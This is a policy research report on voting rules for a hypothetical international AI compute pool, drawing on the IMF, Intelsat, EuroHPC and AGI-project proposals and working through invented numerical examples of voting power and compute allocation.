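### What delegates, elites and the public will accept

In a survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (*Who performs better?*, 2022), about 1,000 delegates to 49 organisations rated how well their own organisation solved problems and how legitimate its decisions were. According to Forethought's summary, delegates rated organisations that decide by consensus lower for problem-solving. Panke and colleagues also found that organisations with independent secretariats tended to get higher ratings for problem-solving, while regional organisations and those that gave access to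 non-governmental groups tended to get higher ratings for legitimacy.

Delegates know these bodies well, but they may judge them by how pleasant or frustrating the meetings are. Their view of secretariats seems to contradict the finding of Sommerer and colleagues that delegation is associated with fewer decisions. Both can be right if capable staff solve problems without asking the states to vote. Consensus does badly in both studies, and because one relies on opinions and the other on counts of decisions, this is one of the more reliable results. States would not necessarily be happier without consensus, because those that expect to lose votes have the most reason to want it, as Lockwood Payton argues. In a compute pool, these would be the contributors if votes were equal and the dependent states if votes were weighted by compute.

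It is less clear whether more votes make a country's leaders accept an organisation. In *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers*, Tallberg and Verhaegen asked political and social elites in six countries about eight institutions. They found only limited support for the common belief that a state's voice in an institution determines how legitimate its elites consider that institution. This casts doubt on the expectation that a few more votes would reconcile rising powers to the IMF.

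McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues (2024) studied public opinion on IMF reform in *Developing-Country Representation and Public Attitudes toward International Organizations*. They argue that people in developing countries are more willing to work with a body that gives more say to developing countries in general, not just to their own. If this also holds for compute, a group of seats for dependent states could win public support even in countries without a seat, and a board on the Global Fund's model would be easier to defend than one would expect from the vote counts alone.

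The most direct test of voting rules is an experiment by Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*. Participants in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States chose between imaginary versions of the UN that differed in nine ways. As Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations* explains, these included how countries' votes were distributed, whether some members had a veto, how large a majority decisions needed and how binding those decisions were. Because each version combines several features, researchers can estimate the effect of one without asking about it directly, a method called conjoint analysis.

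In a survey reported in LSE's *New survey finds public support for increasing UN authority over member states*, many participants wanted the UN to keep or increase its authority over member states, and favoured giving control to bodies that represented citizens more directly. The UN's present rule was often not the most popular option. But participants' preferences also depended on whether their own country would gain or lose influence.

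That last result matters most for a compute pool because it suggests that voters in contributing states would object to losing a veto for much the same reason as their governments. The general enthusiasm for a stronger UN is harder to apply to a pool, since participants gave up nothing by choosing it. An American asked to approve a binding vote that sent domestic chips abroad might answer differently. None of the six countries is small and very poor, so the experiment also provides little evidence about opinion in the states that would depend most on a pool.

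A fair voting rule would probably not win public acceptance by itself. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, another survey experiment, found that an organisation's legitimacy depends on more than one quality. People may care about both how an organisation makes decisions and whether it works, so a pool with equal votes could still lose support if the compute arrived late.

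### What can be applied to compute

The strongest lesson for a pool is to limit case-by-case discretion, as IDA's formula does. A pool could do this under any of the four voting rules, so such limits are useful to negotiators who can't agree on a voting rule.

The studies are much less helpful on how votes would work with one dominant contributor. Sommerer and colleagues adjusted for whether an organisation had a single unrivalled great power and found no significant effect on the number of decisions. But a country can be the strongest member without supplying 72% of what the organisation distributes. At the IMF, countries other than the United States hold five-sixths of the votes, and most of them are rich enough to lend. If the United States left a compute pool, the other members could not replace its share at any price while the cap lasted.

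Lending is also an imperfect comparison because a shareholder that loses an argument over an IMF loan usually gets its money back, while a contributor never gets back an hour of computing. Contributors might therefore care more about allocation than shareholders do about ordinary loans, and interfere more often. But a rescue loan can decide whether a friendly government survives, and few requests for compute would be as urgent.

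The closest precedent for such an unequal membership is probably Intelsat, the satellite organisation, which based votes on members' use of the system. Its first agreements limited the share new members could take, which guaranteed the United States at least 50.5% of the votes. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%, regardless of how much traffic was American, and added an assembly in which each state had one vote. The United States accepted both changes. By then, it had run the system largely on its own terms for nearly a decade, and other countries had begun to develop their own satellites.

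## Voting rules written into proposals for international AI bodies

Intelsat is also the model for one of the most detailed voting rules proposed for an international AI project. No government has adopted any of the plans below, so they can't show how a rule works in practice. They are better evidence of what their designers think governments would accept, and most of the designers worry mainly about the United States.

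None of these proposals describes a pool that shares out compute under a worldwide cap. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) comes fairly close, combining a global cap on compute with a multinational consortium for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do nearly all the economically useful work people do). But its cap limits the compute used to train any one AI system, and the consortium's purpose is democratic oversight of advanced AI. Most of the other plans are also for building AGI. Their members would share profits or access to models, and would rarely have chip-hours to divide. The designers still had to decide how much say to give the country with most of the chips.

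### How Intelsat turned use into votes

Intelsat's members jointly owned its communications satellites and paid for the capacity they used. Under the 1964 founding agreement, a member's quota determined its votes and its share of the costs and satellites (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966). Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

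The United States started with 61 of the 100 votes. Fifteen European members together had 30.5, and Canada, Australia and Japan had the other 8.5. Ordinary questions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could decide them without other members' support, but a quorum also required the presence of other members with at least 8.5 votes.

The rule requiring 12.5 votes on top of the largest member's covered fourteen kinds of decision. After 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5, exactly the number of votes that Canada, Australia and Japan had together, but only for choosing the first global satellites and for the budgets, contracts and launches needed to build the system. On other questions, such as the charges for using the satellites and the terms for new members, a united Europe could block a decision indefinitely.

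The limit on new members' votes, which protected the American majority, was 17% in total. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

A state with 72% of the votes in a compute pool could meet a fixed two-thirds threshold alone. If the threshold were instead "the largest member's votes plus 12.5", the largest member would need partners whatever its share, as long as the other members together held at least 12.5 votes.

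The American negotiators had kept the talks out of the United Nations, partly because they expected developing countries there to favour one nation, one vote. To get good terms quickly, they promised Europe a new agreement within a few years, by which time all sides expected the American lead in satellites to have shrunk. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make such a promise about AI if its dominance is growing, as the recent figures on new compute suggest it is.

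### The permanent agreement

The second INTELSAT agreement took effect in 1973, and its text appears in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). Each member's investment now had to match its measured share of traffic, and its votes on the board of governors depended mainly on its international traffic. Any votes a governor held above the 40% cap went in equal parts to the other governors, which helped those with the fewest votes most.

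This cap alone could still have left the United States with a veto, because a decision normally needed the support of at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes. But a proposal could also pass if all but three governors supported it, however few votes they had. On a board of 23, any 20 governors were enough. A state with 40% of the votes therefore needed three allies to be sure of stopping a proposal.

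The board used weighted votes to recommend general rules for allotting satellite capacity. A meeting of all the investing governments and telecommunications companies, with one vote each, then had to adopt them by a two-thirds majority, so neither the large users nor a majority of small ones could write the rules alone. A compute pool could do the same for its formula, with a board of contributors proposing changes and all the member states accepting or rejecting them.

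Smaller members had other protections. Groups of at least five members from one region could claim up to five board seats in total, however little they had invested. Intelsat also had to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service. When competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, poor countries, which would otherwise have paid much more, got the same cuts. This rule probably helped them more than their votes did, but it depended on rich members' support for the organisation. That support faded after the Cold War, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

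### Votes by use when use is rationed

Votes can also be based on how much each member uses the system, rather than on payment or statehood. This gives more say to those who would suffer most if the system failed, and votes can adjust quickly to new circumstances. Intelsat updated its board votes once a year to match the latest investment shares, without the long ratifications that delay changes in IMF quotas.

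Each Intelsat member paid in proportion to its own traffic. In a compute pool, by contrast, dependent states would use most of the hours and pay for few of them, while the contributors would mostly use their own chips at home. Dependent states would have a majority if votes followed use of the pool, but the United States would have one if votes followed use of all compute, including chips outside the pool. Negotiators who agreed on "votes by use" would still have to decide which use to count, and therefore who would hold the majority.

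Curl suggests that an AI research body could charge each country by its number of researchers, which is close to charging by use. At CERN, Italy would then pay more than Germany, because 16.1% of the personnel are Italian and 9.3% are German. Curl would consider keeping votes equal, whereas Intelsat tied both payments and votes to use.

Rationing would also distort votes based on use. Intelsat's first agreement required the governing committee to meet all requests for capacity as far as it could, so traffic was a reasonable measure of demand. In a capped pool, a state's use would mainly reflect what the pool had allowed it. Suppose two states each need 100,000 chip-hours, but the first gets 60,000 and the second gets 20,000. If votes follow use, the first will have three times as many votes as the second when the pool divides the next year's hours. States would also have a reason to run pointless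 jobs to protect their votes.

Intelsat had a mild version of this circularity. Its committee had to give "due consideration" to members' quotas when it allotted capacity, so a large estimate of use could help a member get more capacity. A minimum investment share let members with no traffic keep their stake, but it gave them very little voting weight.

A pool could avoid this circularity by basing votes on the compute each state was entitled to under a formula, whether or not the pool delivered it. Votes would then in effect follow population or need. Actual use seems a poor basis for votes on who gets compute, though it might suit practical questions that heavy users know most about, such as when to close a data centre for repairs.

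### An "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill adapts Intelsat to AI. Members of the project would agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ computing operations outside it without its permission. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill divides the project's equity, and with it the votes, as follows:

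- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 10% for all countries in good standing, meaning mainly those that don't train very large models without permission (half of it in equal shares and half by population)
- 23% for sale in stages to other governments, companies and individuals, of whom only governments could vote

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which company builds the AI, when to release a model, whether a country is in good standing, and any amendment to the treaty.

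MacAskill's main reason for the American majority is feasibility. The United States leads in AI, and the most likely alternative is an American project, public or private, in which other countries have no formal say. Letting one country settle routine questions should also make the project faster. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the aim is to get most of the benefits of an international project by giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions.

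The choice of founders follows the same reasoning. Five of them already share sensitive intelligence, and the other four are essential to making chips. MacAskill leaves out China because he assumes the United States would refuse it, and Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. Forethought's proposal calls this membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". MacAskill thinks the plan may still be the only feasible way to get some international control over AGI, but warns that many details are probably wrong. Forethought doesn't plan to develop the work further.

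One of those details matters a good deal. The American share of the votes is 52% only if every share carries a vote, and shares that companies buy would not. The shares reserved for countries in good standing may not either, since MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. If shares without votes dropped out of the count, the result would depend on who bought the 23%:

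| Buyers of the 23% | Do the reserved shares vote? | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Yes | 52% | 67% |
| Governments | No | 58% | 74% |
| Companies | Yes | 68% | 87% |
| Companies | No | 78% | 100% |

If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself. The only remaining check on it would be the separate count of founders, which the draft treaty attached to the plan omits.

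Measuring the threshold against all equity, including shares without votes, would have nearly the opposite effect. In the last row's case, the founders' combined 67% of equity would barely exceed two-thirds, so any founder with even half a per cent could block a major decision. A treaty would have to specify which total the threshold uses.

The plan's equity shares offer the states that would depend on a compute pool some income and a reason to behave well, but very little protection. If about 190 countries were in good standing, a country with 1% of the world's people would get roughly 0.08% of the equity. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. The members could also take away a country's good standing, and its equity with it, in a vote that the country would probably have no part in.

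MacAskill expects other countries to join because they could otherwise end up with no control over AGI and few of its benefits. This plausibly explains why they would sign, but it is a weak argument for the terms. The eight smaller founders get better terms because they have something to bargain with. MacAskill suggests, for example, that the chip-making countries could threaten to withhold equipment from an American project, which most dependent states could not do.

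### Shares in a company, or a seat without a vote

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting one or more companies develop AGI and encouraging people and governments around the world to buy their shares. Votes would follow ownership, and there might be several classes of share. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares have one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares 1,000, and all earn a share of the profits. Anyone could buy class A shares. The other classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to founders and other key parties. Each foreign country might be subject to a high cap, such as 20%.

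Bostrom argues that existing property law is sturdier than a new institution, and that foreign investors would have less reason to sabotage a project they partly owned. He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, but argues that they would have even less in a project owned entirely by the United States. He supports this with Gini coefficients, which run from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership, and would be about 0.96 for an American national project even if all Americans had an equal stake in it.

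The comparison is fair for profits but less so for control. If the company issued equal numbers of the three classes, class C would earn a third of the profits and cast 99% of the votes. Bostrom's numbers are only illustrative, and the paper favours spreading votes widely. But founders who held class C shares would have little reason to give them up. Charities or sovereign wealth funds could buy shares for people who can't afford them, but the purchases would need funding.

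Shareholders would have no right to compute. The company would choose its customers and prices, subject to the laws of the host country, which could restrict exports. A dependent state might spend its dividends on chip-hours, though a cap would raise their price. It could also sell its shares in a financial crisis and permanently lose its votes. No state loses its vote in that way at the IMF or the General Assembly.

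Belfield expects even less formal power-sharing in a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state and IMF-style weighting, and thinks each would risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Belfield thinks the American government would probably make the decisions instead, after informing or consulting its partners. The partners would still have some influence, because they could withdraw money, specialists and chip-making equipment that the project would need.

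Belfield draws a comparison with the programme that built the F-35 fighter. It placed the participating countries in three tiers, reflecting their financial contributions, how much technology they received and the order in which they got access. If compute were shared this way, the states with the fewest chips would get access last. They would also lack the threat of withdrawal that gives the allies in Belfield's proposal their influence.

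The American record at Intelsat gives some reason to doubt this forecast, the bluntest of the three. But the United States accepted limits there mainly to win over other countries during the Cold War, and satellites mattered less to its security than advanced AI would.

### Vetoes built into the machines

All three designers recognise that votes may not bind a country that hosts the machines. MacAskill would place half the data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and give every founder's leaders access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt each finished model and divide the pieces among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed.

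Bostrom suggests a more flexible version, in which a group of countries would each hold a digital key and regularly send signals to the American data centres. The centres would keep running only while enough signals arrived, so any two-thirds of the group could stop them, but no country could do so alone. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it, which would give each party a veto.

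Such devices are better suited to an AGI project than to a compute pool. They are meant to stop the host from seizing something valuable, and switching everything off does that. A state that depends on a compute pool worries instead that the host will stop the supply. If it used the switch in protest, it would lose its own compute, while the host might have plenty of other chips. The threat could still deter a host that wanted to take the whole pool. Spreading the machines over several countries would help more against a host that delivered late.

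### Pools without a dominant member

In 2024, the United Nations' advisory body on AI recommended a global fund for AI, partly to help countries without enough computing power use shared machines. The fund is closer in purpose to a compute pool than any of the AGI projects, although it did not depend on a cap. Bostrom regards the advisory body's other proposals, such as a scientific panel and training programmes, as modest and far from a means of governing AGI. The World AI Cooperation Organization, where China has accepted equal votes, has no compute to divide.

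Belfield sketches a joint project that middle-sized US allies might start if the United States shut them out of its own. It could combine chip-making in the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers from Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield gives no voting rule for the project and doubts that it would be a convincing threat, because the East Asian members rely on the United States for their defence.

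Members would find it easier to agree on a voting rule than in a pool that included the United States. No member would have close to 72% of the chips, so contribution-weighted votes would not automatically give control to one government, and a double majority would protect contributors as a group. However, the pool's supply would be limited, because all countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the world's compute, and several of the largest holders among them might prefer a private deal with the United States.

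Even a coalition that never built its own pool could improve its members' position in a larger one. The European governments negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat, and MacAskill recommends that other democracies form a coalition before they approach the United States about AGI. Under the 1964 rule, if the United States had 72 votes, China 10 and the remaining states 18, the United States would need 12.5 votes from others for a major decision. China's 10 would not be enough, so the remaining states could block the decision by voting together. If the requirement fell to 8.5 after 60 days, China's votes would be enough and the coalition would lose its veto.

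## The four rules applied to one hypothetical compute pool

The hypothetical pool has 100 member states, which together supply 100 units of compute. All the numbers are invented. State A supplies 55 units and State B supplies 20. Eight middle contributors supply 2.5 units each, and ninety dependent states supply the last 5 units between them, or about 0.06 each. A is less dominant than the United States would be in a pool that matched the present distribution of chips, so the results are somewhat more favorable to the other members than they would be in that pool.

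### Votes in proportion to compute

If votes follow contributions, A wins every vote at a simple majority, and the other 99 states never change a result.

A would keep its majority even if the pool added basic votes on the IMF's scale, 5.502% of the total. It would get 1% of the basic votes and 55% of the rest, or 52.0% of all votes. The ninety's combined share would rise from 5% to 9.7%.

Basic votes would have to exceed 9.3% of the total to end A's majority, and 11.8% to let the ninety dependent states block a decision that needs 85% of the vote. If A supplied 72 units, as the United States might, the first figure would be 31%. With basic votes at 10%, A would lose its majority but still have 49.6%, and could win with the support of any three dependent states. To outvote A, the other contributors would all have to vote together and win over at least 88 of the ninety.

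A higher threshold limits A more, but B gets most of the benefit. At 70%, A and B can pass anything together because they have 75% of the votes. At 85%, B can block a decision alone, and A and B need four middle contributors to pass one. The ninety can't block a decision at either threshold.

If the ninety vote as a bloc, the pool has 11 voters and 2,048 possible combinations of yes and no votes. At a 70% threshold, 712 combinations pass, and A votes yes in all of them. At 85%, 410 pass, and both A and B vote yes in all of them. On the voting power index described earlier, the higher threshold cuts A's share of power from 44.6% to 33.1% and raises B's from 19.5% to 33.1%. The ninety's share falls from 7.9% to 6.8%.

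At the 70% threshold, adding IMF-style basic votes raises the ninety's share of power to 11.0%, but it also raises A's and B's shares and lowers the middle contributors' share. If B and the ninety both oppose a proposal, basic votes increase the number of middle contributors A needs from six to all eight. At 85%, basic votes triple the ninety's share to 21.0%, although the ninety still can't block anything. Their support can now replace that of four middle contributors instead of two, which gives the large states a reason to seek it.

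### A second count, a second group or equal votes

Under the GEF's double majority, a proposal needs 60 states and 60 units. A can block by itself because the others have only 45 units. B can't block alone, but any 41 states can, so the ninety can block with fewer than half of their votes.

The other contributors do surprisingly badly under this rule. B and the eight middle contributors supply 40 units, just short of a veto. A and the ninety have exactly 60, so together they could pass anything over the objections of all nine. If the ninety always voted the same way, B and the middle contributors would have no voting power.

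Capping A at 40% of the contribution-weighted vote and sharing the rest among the others would be a weak remedy, because A could still block a decision with the support of a single dependent state. With a cap of 35%, A would need the support of B, two middle contributors or most of the ninety.

The Global Fund's rule can be applied to the pool by giving each of the ten contributors one seat and grouping the other ninety states into ten constituencies of nine. A proposal then needs votes from seven seats in each group. No state can block a proposal alone, but any four seats in one group can, so A needs three other contributors to block one. If constituencies decide their votes by internal majority, five states control a seat, so 20 of the ninety, five in each of four constituencies, could block a proposal.

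A contributor in A's position would worry more about how few states could pass a decision. Seven middle contributors and 35 dependent states could outvote everyone else while supplying about 19% of the compute. Filling the contributor seats differently could change this. Under the Global Fund's own formula, which normally requires a constituency to provide 6% of contributions, the eight middle contributors could fill only two seats. A and B would hold the other two and could block decisions together.

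With equal votes, the ninety can pass any proposal, even if it requires a two-thirds majority. The ten contributors would need 24 of the ninety to join them to block a proposal at that threshold. They could block one on their own only if the threshold were above 90%.

The shares of voting power under each rule, with the ninety again voting as one, are:

| Rule | A | B | Each middle contributor | The ninety |
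|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes, simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted votes, 70% | 44.6% | 19.5% | 3.5% | 7.9% |
| The same with IMF-style basic votes | 45.9% | 23.6% | 2.4% | 11.0% |
| Weighted votes, 85% | 33.1% | 33.1% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| The same with IMF-style basic votes | 28.3% | 28.3% | 2.8% | 21.0% |
| Double majority (GEF) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Two groups (Global Fund) | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 17.3% |
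| Equal votes, two-thirds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The ninety would not always vote together, so the zeros and the 100% for equal votes exaggerate.

### One dispute under every rule

Suppose that each member can initially use as much compute as it supplies, and that someone proposes moving 10 units, a tenth of the pool, from A to the ninety. A would lose 18% of its compute, while the ninety's would triple from 5 units to 15. A opposes the proposal and the ninety support it. The table also shows what it would take to move some of the ninety's compute to A instead. The weighted votes do not include basic votes.

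| Rule | Who can block alone | Can the ninety block? | Moving 10 units from A to the ninety | Moving the ninety's compute to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, simple majority | A | No | Fails | Passes on A's vote alone |
| Weighted, 70% | A | No | Fails | Passes with A and B |
| Weighted, 85% | A, B | No | Fails | Passes with A, B and four middle contributors |
| Double majority | A | Yes, with any 41 states | Fails | Needs at least 50 of the ninety |
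| Two groups | Nobody | Yes, with four seats | Passes if seven of the other nine contributors agree | Needs seven of the ninety's ten seats |
| Equal votes, two-thirds | Nobody | Yes, with 34 votes | Passes on the ninety's votes alone | Needs at least 57 of the ninety |

Under weighted voting, the ninety can neither gain compute nor protect what they have. The double majority protects them from losing compute, but they still need A's consent to get more. The first allocation would therefore tend to last, which makes it very important under this rule.

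With two groups, the outcome depends on B and the middle contributors, who lose nothing from this transfer but might fear being next. A could try to buy their votes. If A promised three middle contributors one unit each, their compute would rise by 40% and A would save seven units. The ninety could make the same offer to seven contributors, but would keep only three of their ten units. Buying votes this way takes less compute for the side that only has to block the transfer.

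With equal votes, the ninety can easily pass the transfer, but they might not get the compute. A will comply only if membership is worth at least 10 units to it, for instance because it values the other members' acceptance of the cap that highly. Even then, the ninety could propose the same transfer again the following year. A contributor could accept equal votes more readily if the treaty limited how much of its compute the members could ever reassign.

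If the ninety states won compute, they could also lose votes. On a few questions about access to its money, the IMF adds votes for members whose currency it has lent out and subtracts votes from members that have borrowed. A borrower can lose up to a quarter of the votes it gets from its quota. If the pool copied this rule after the transfer, the ninety states' share would drop from 5% to 3.7% and A's would rise to 56.8%.

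### Counting compute that ages

All these results assume that A keeps supplying 55% of the compute, which would require it to keep buying chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the pool tripled in a year and A added nothing, A's share would fall from 55% to 18%.

A cap would rule out growth like that, but members would still replace old chips with faster ones. Suppose that over two years the other 99 states replace every chip with one that is twice as fast, and A replaces none. A's share of the votes then depends on what the treaty counts:

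| What earns votes | A's share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in service | 55% | A keeps its majority |
| Working capacity | 38% | A loses its majority, and its veto under the double majority |
| All capacity ever delivered, including retired chips | 29% | A also loses its veto at a 70% threshold |

If only A did the replacing, its share of working capacity would rise to 71%, and it could pass decisions alone under a 70% threshold. This case is closer to the present trend, since the American share of new compute has been rising.

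Working capacity seems the fairest of the three measures because it reflects what the pool's users can actually run. Counting chips would reward contributors for handing over old machines and keeping the new ones. The choice of measure matters even over a single quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that their total computing power doubled.

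Working capacity can be measured in more than one way, and the choice affects B's share of the votes. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared two measures of the world's AI chips. Raw speed at 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second figure uses an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. If B's contribution grew by these factors while everyone else's stayed the same, B would have 39% of the votes on the first measure and a majority of 53% on the second.

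Neither measure is wrong. Many dependent states would mainly want to run existing models, so the second might suit them better, while a state that wanted to train its own models could reasonably prefer the first. The pool could run a standard set of test jobs on every contributor's machines and average the results, much as statisticians price a fixed basket of goods. Members would still argue over which test jobs to include.

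Market prices reflect how buyers weigh all these features, but price measures can differ by enough to decide whether A keeps its majority. A would lose it if the pool undervalued its chips by just over 18% relative to everyone else's. In October 2026, the Nvidia H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual rentals, 22% below the median advertised price of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A treaty that used prices would have to name one index and apply it to every member.

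People in the industry also disagree about how fast chips lose their value:

- Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that their useful life is far shorter than companies' accounts assume. It points to heat damage and to Nvidia's GB200, which runs models four to five times as fast as the H100.
- Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, replies that cloud companies have kept older chips for seven to nine years and did not retire them because they had stopped working. At one American research centre, staff replaced fewer than 1% of chips a year. Zeoli does accept that a chip earns most of its money early.
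- Rental prices have recently favoured the optimists. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. CoreWeave, a cloud company, has rented out chips from 2020 on contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

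These claims conflict less than they appear to, because the price of an old chip can rise during a shortage even as its share of total capacity shrinks. A cap would make compute permanently scarce, so members would probably keep old chips running for a long time. The pool could use those chips, but that doesn't mean members should keep getting the same share of votes for them.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* notes that a chip is worth almost nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than the market would pay for its output. A contributor could give old chips like this to the pool, receive votes for them and leave the other members to pay the running costs. The treaty could prevent this by subtracting those costs from the value of the contribution, or by making the contributor pay them.

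### A working pool in Europe

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) has written rules for several of these problems. It buys supercomputers with money from the EU and participating states, and shares out time on them. Under its 2021 regulation, the EU pays up to half the cost of the largest machines and has half the votes on the governing board. No decision can pass without the EU's votes, so its position is a little like A's.

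The states share the other half of the votes, but the method depends on the question:

- On the rules for using the EU's share of the hours, each state has an equal vote.
- On which country will host a new machine, a proposal needs 55% of the EU's participating member states, with 65% of their population.
- On tenders for a machine, or on selling or scrapping it, states vote in proportion to what they put into that machine. A proposal needs 75% of all votes, including the EU's.

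A state's votes on a machine last until EuroHPC sells it, retires it or transfers it to the host. In-kind contributions count only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them beforehand.

This is a clever way to deal with ageing chips, because a state that hands over obsolete machines gets a say only over those machines and so has no reason to inflate their value to influence who gets compute. In the imagined pool, A could have 55% of the votes on when to replace its chips and one vote in 100 on the access rules, although A would presumably want a veto on those too.

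The comparison has limits. Most of the participating states are members of the EU and help decide how it uses its half of the votes, whereas the ninety would have no say in A's government. Equal votes also apply to at most half the hours, because the EU gets a share of each machine's time in proportion to what it paid, and the rest goes to the host country or the group of countries that financed the machine together.

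### Who can switch the machines off

Suppose the pool adopts equal votes and the ninety win their 10 units. If A's chips are at home, it can ignore the result, leaving everyone with what they had before. If A leaves, the pool shrinks from 100 units to 45. The ninety would keep the 5 units they supply and could get more only from B and the middle contributors.

One remedy is to spread the machines out. If no state hosted more than 20 units, the pool would still have at least 80 after any one host switched off its machines. But A would have to move 35 units abroad, where other governments could seize them, and would probably refuse. The limit would also have to apply to capacity, not to the number of sites, because data centres differ so much in size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in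 Tennessee.

Moving only the machines that serve the ninety would be cheaper. The ninety need 15 units after the transfer and already supply 5, so A would have to send 10 units abroad instead of 35. If five host countries held equal shares of the 15 units, a hostile host could take only 3. A's own users would keep working on machines at home, which would make the arrangement much easier for A to accept.

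Holding the machines would not protect the ninety for long if A stopped replacing them. If every other machine in the pool doubled in speed and these did not, their share of the pool's capacity would fall from 15% to 8%. They would also need spare parts and software updates, mostly from companies in the contributing states. A treaty would therefore have to specify when contributors must deliver replacements, as well as where the machines are located.

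The IMF faced a version of this problem with its gold. Its Articles initially required at least half of the gold to be held in the country hosting its headquarters (the United States) and at least 40% in the four other members with the largest quotas. Each member guarantees the Fund against losses if its chosen depository fails or defaults. The Fund's property is immune from seizure by any government, and in an emergency its Executive Board may move the gold somewhere safer.

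For compute, a guarantee of this kind would have to require the host to replace lost chip-hours within days, from other machines. Gold returned after a year is still worth about as much, but a hospital can't use last year's chip-hours. The pool has one advantage over the Fund, since it could move many jobs to another country over the internet, as long as it kept some machines there in reserve.

Someone would need authority to order such a move without waiting for a board meeting. At the Global Fund, the chair and vice-chair can take urgent decisions between meetings, and the posts alternate between the donor and implementer groups. If they disagree, the chair decides. At EuroHPC, the executive director must give direct access to emergency services that the EU considers essential. In a compute pool, a head of staff with standing instructions would be safer for the ninety than a chair who might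 come from A.

EuroHPC controls its hosts through contracts that require them to provide access, keep audited records of who used the machine and report them every year. A country that hosts one of the larger machines must normally wait at least five years from its selection before it can compete for another, which spreads the machines around. If a host breaks the agreement, the case goes to the EU's Court of Justice. The audits and the waiting period would work equally well in a worldwide pool, but no court has similar authority over A and B.

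### Guaranteed shares and fixed formulas

The treaty could also guarantee the ninety a minimum amount of compute, so they would not have to win it in a vote. The wording of the guarantee matters most when supply falls. If it is 15% of the pool and A leaves, the ninety get 15% of 45 units, or 6.75, which is less than half of what they had. If it is a fixed 15 units, B and the middle contributors must give up 10 of their 40 units to honour it, and some of them might leave too.

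No guarantee can fully make up for losing more than half the pool, but smaller shortages are much easier to handle. If a fifth of the supply fails and everyone takes the same percentage cut, the ninety drop from 15 units to 12. If the ninety have first claim on what is left, they keep all 15, and the contributors lose 24% of their compute instead of 20%. The contributors' extra loss is modest because the ninety use so little, and it protects the states with the fewest alternatives.

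First claim would also help discourage selective cuts, because a host that delivered less than it had promised would reduce its own entitlement, or its fellow contributors', before it hurt the ninety. First claim would work only if the pool controlled enough machines outside A to deliver the protected hours, so it complements spreading the sites.

Dividing the guaranteed compute among the ninety requires a formula, and it can be a strict one. When the IMF issues special drawing rights, every participant gets the same percentage of its quota, so the governors can't give an ally a larger percentage or leave out an opponent.

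A pool could be equally strict without using quotas, which favour large economies. It might divide a third of the ninety states' 15 units equally among them and the rest by population. A state with 1% of their combined population would get about 0.16 units, nearly three times what an average dependent state supplies. One with 0.01% would get just under 0.06, enough to maintain some useful service.

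The security of the formula depends on the rule for amending it. If amendments needed 85% of contribution-weighted votes, A, B and four middle contributors could abolish the ninety's guarantee. With equal votes, the ninety could double that guarantee without any contributor's support. The double majority and the two-group rule would both require consent from many dependent states and at least some contributors. The double majority would also give A a veto, which would reassure A but could leave an outdated formula in place for decades.

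The treaty could reduce that risk by fixing shares of working capacity instead of numbers of chips, and by updating population figures automatically. The ninety would then receive faster chips as the rest of the pool did, without anyone having to reopen the agreement. The same formula could cap what each contributor owed, so that A would know before it joined how much it could lose at most.
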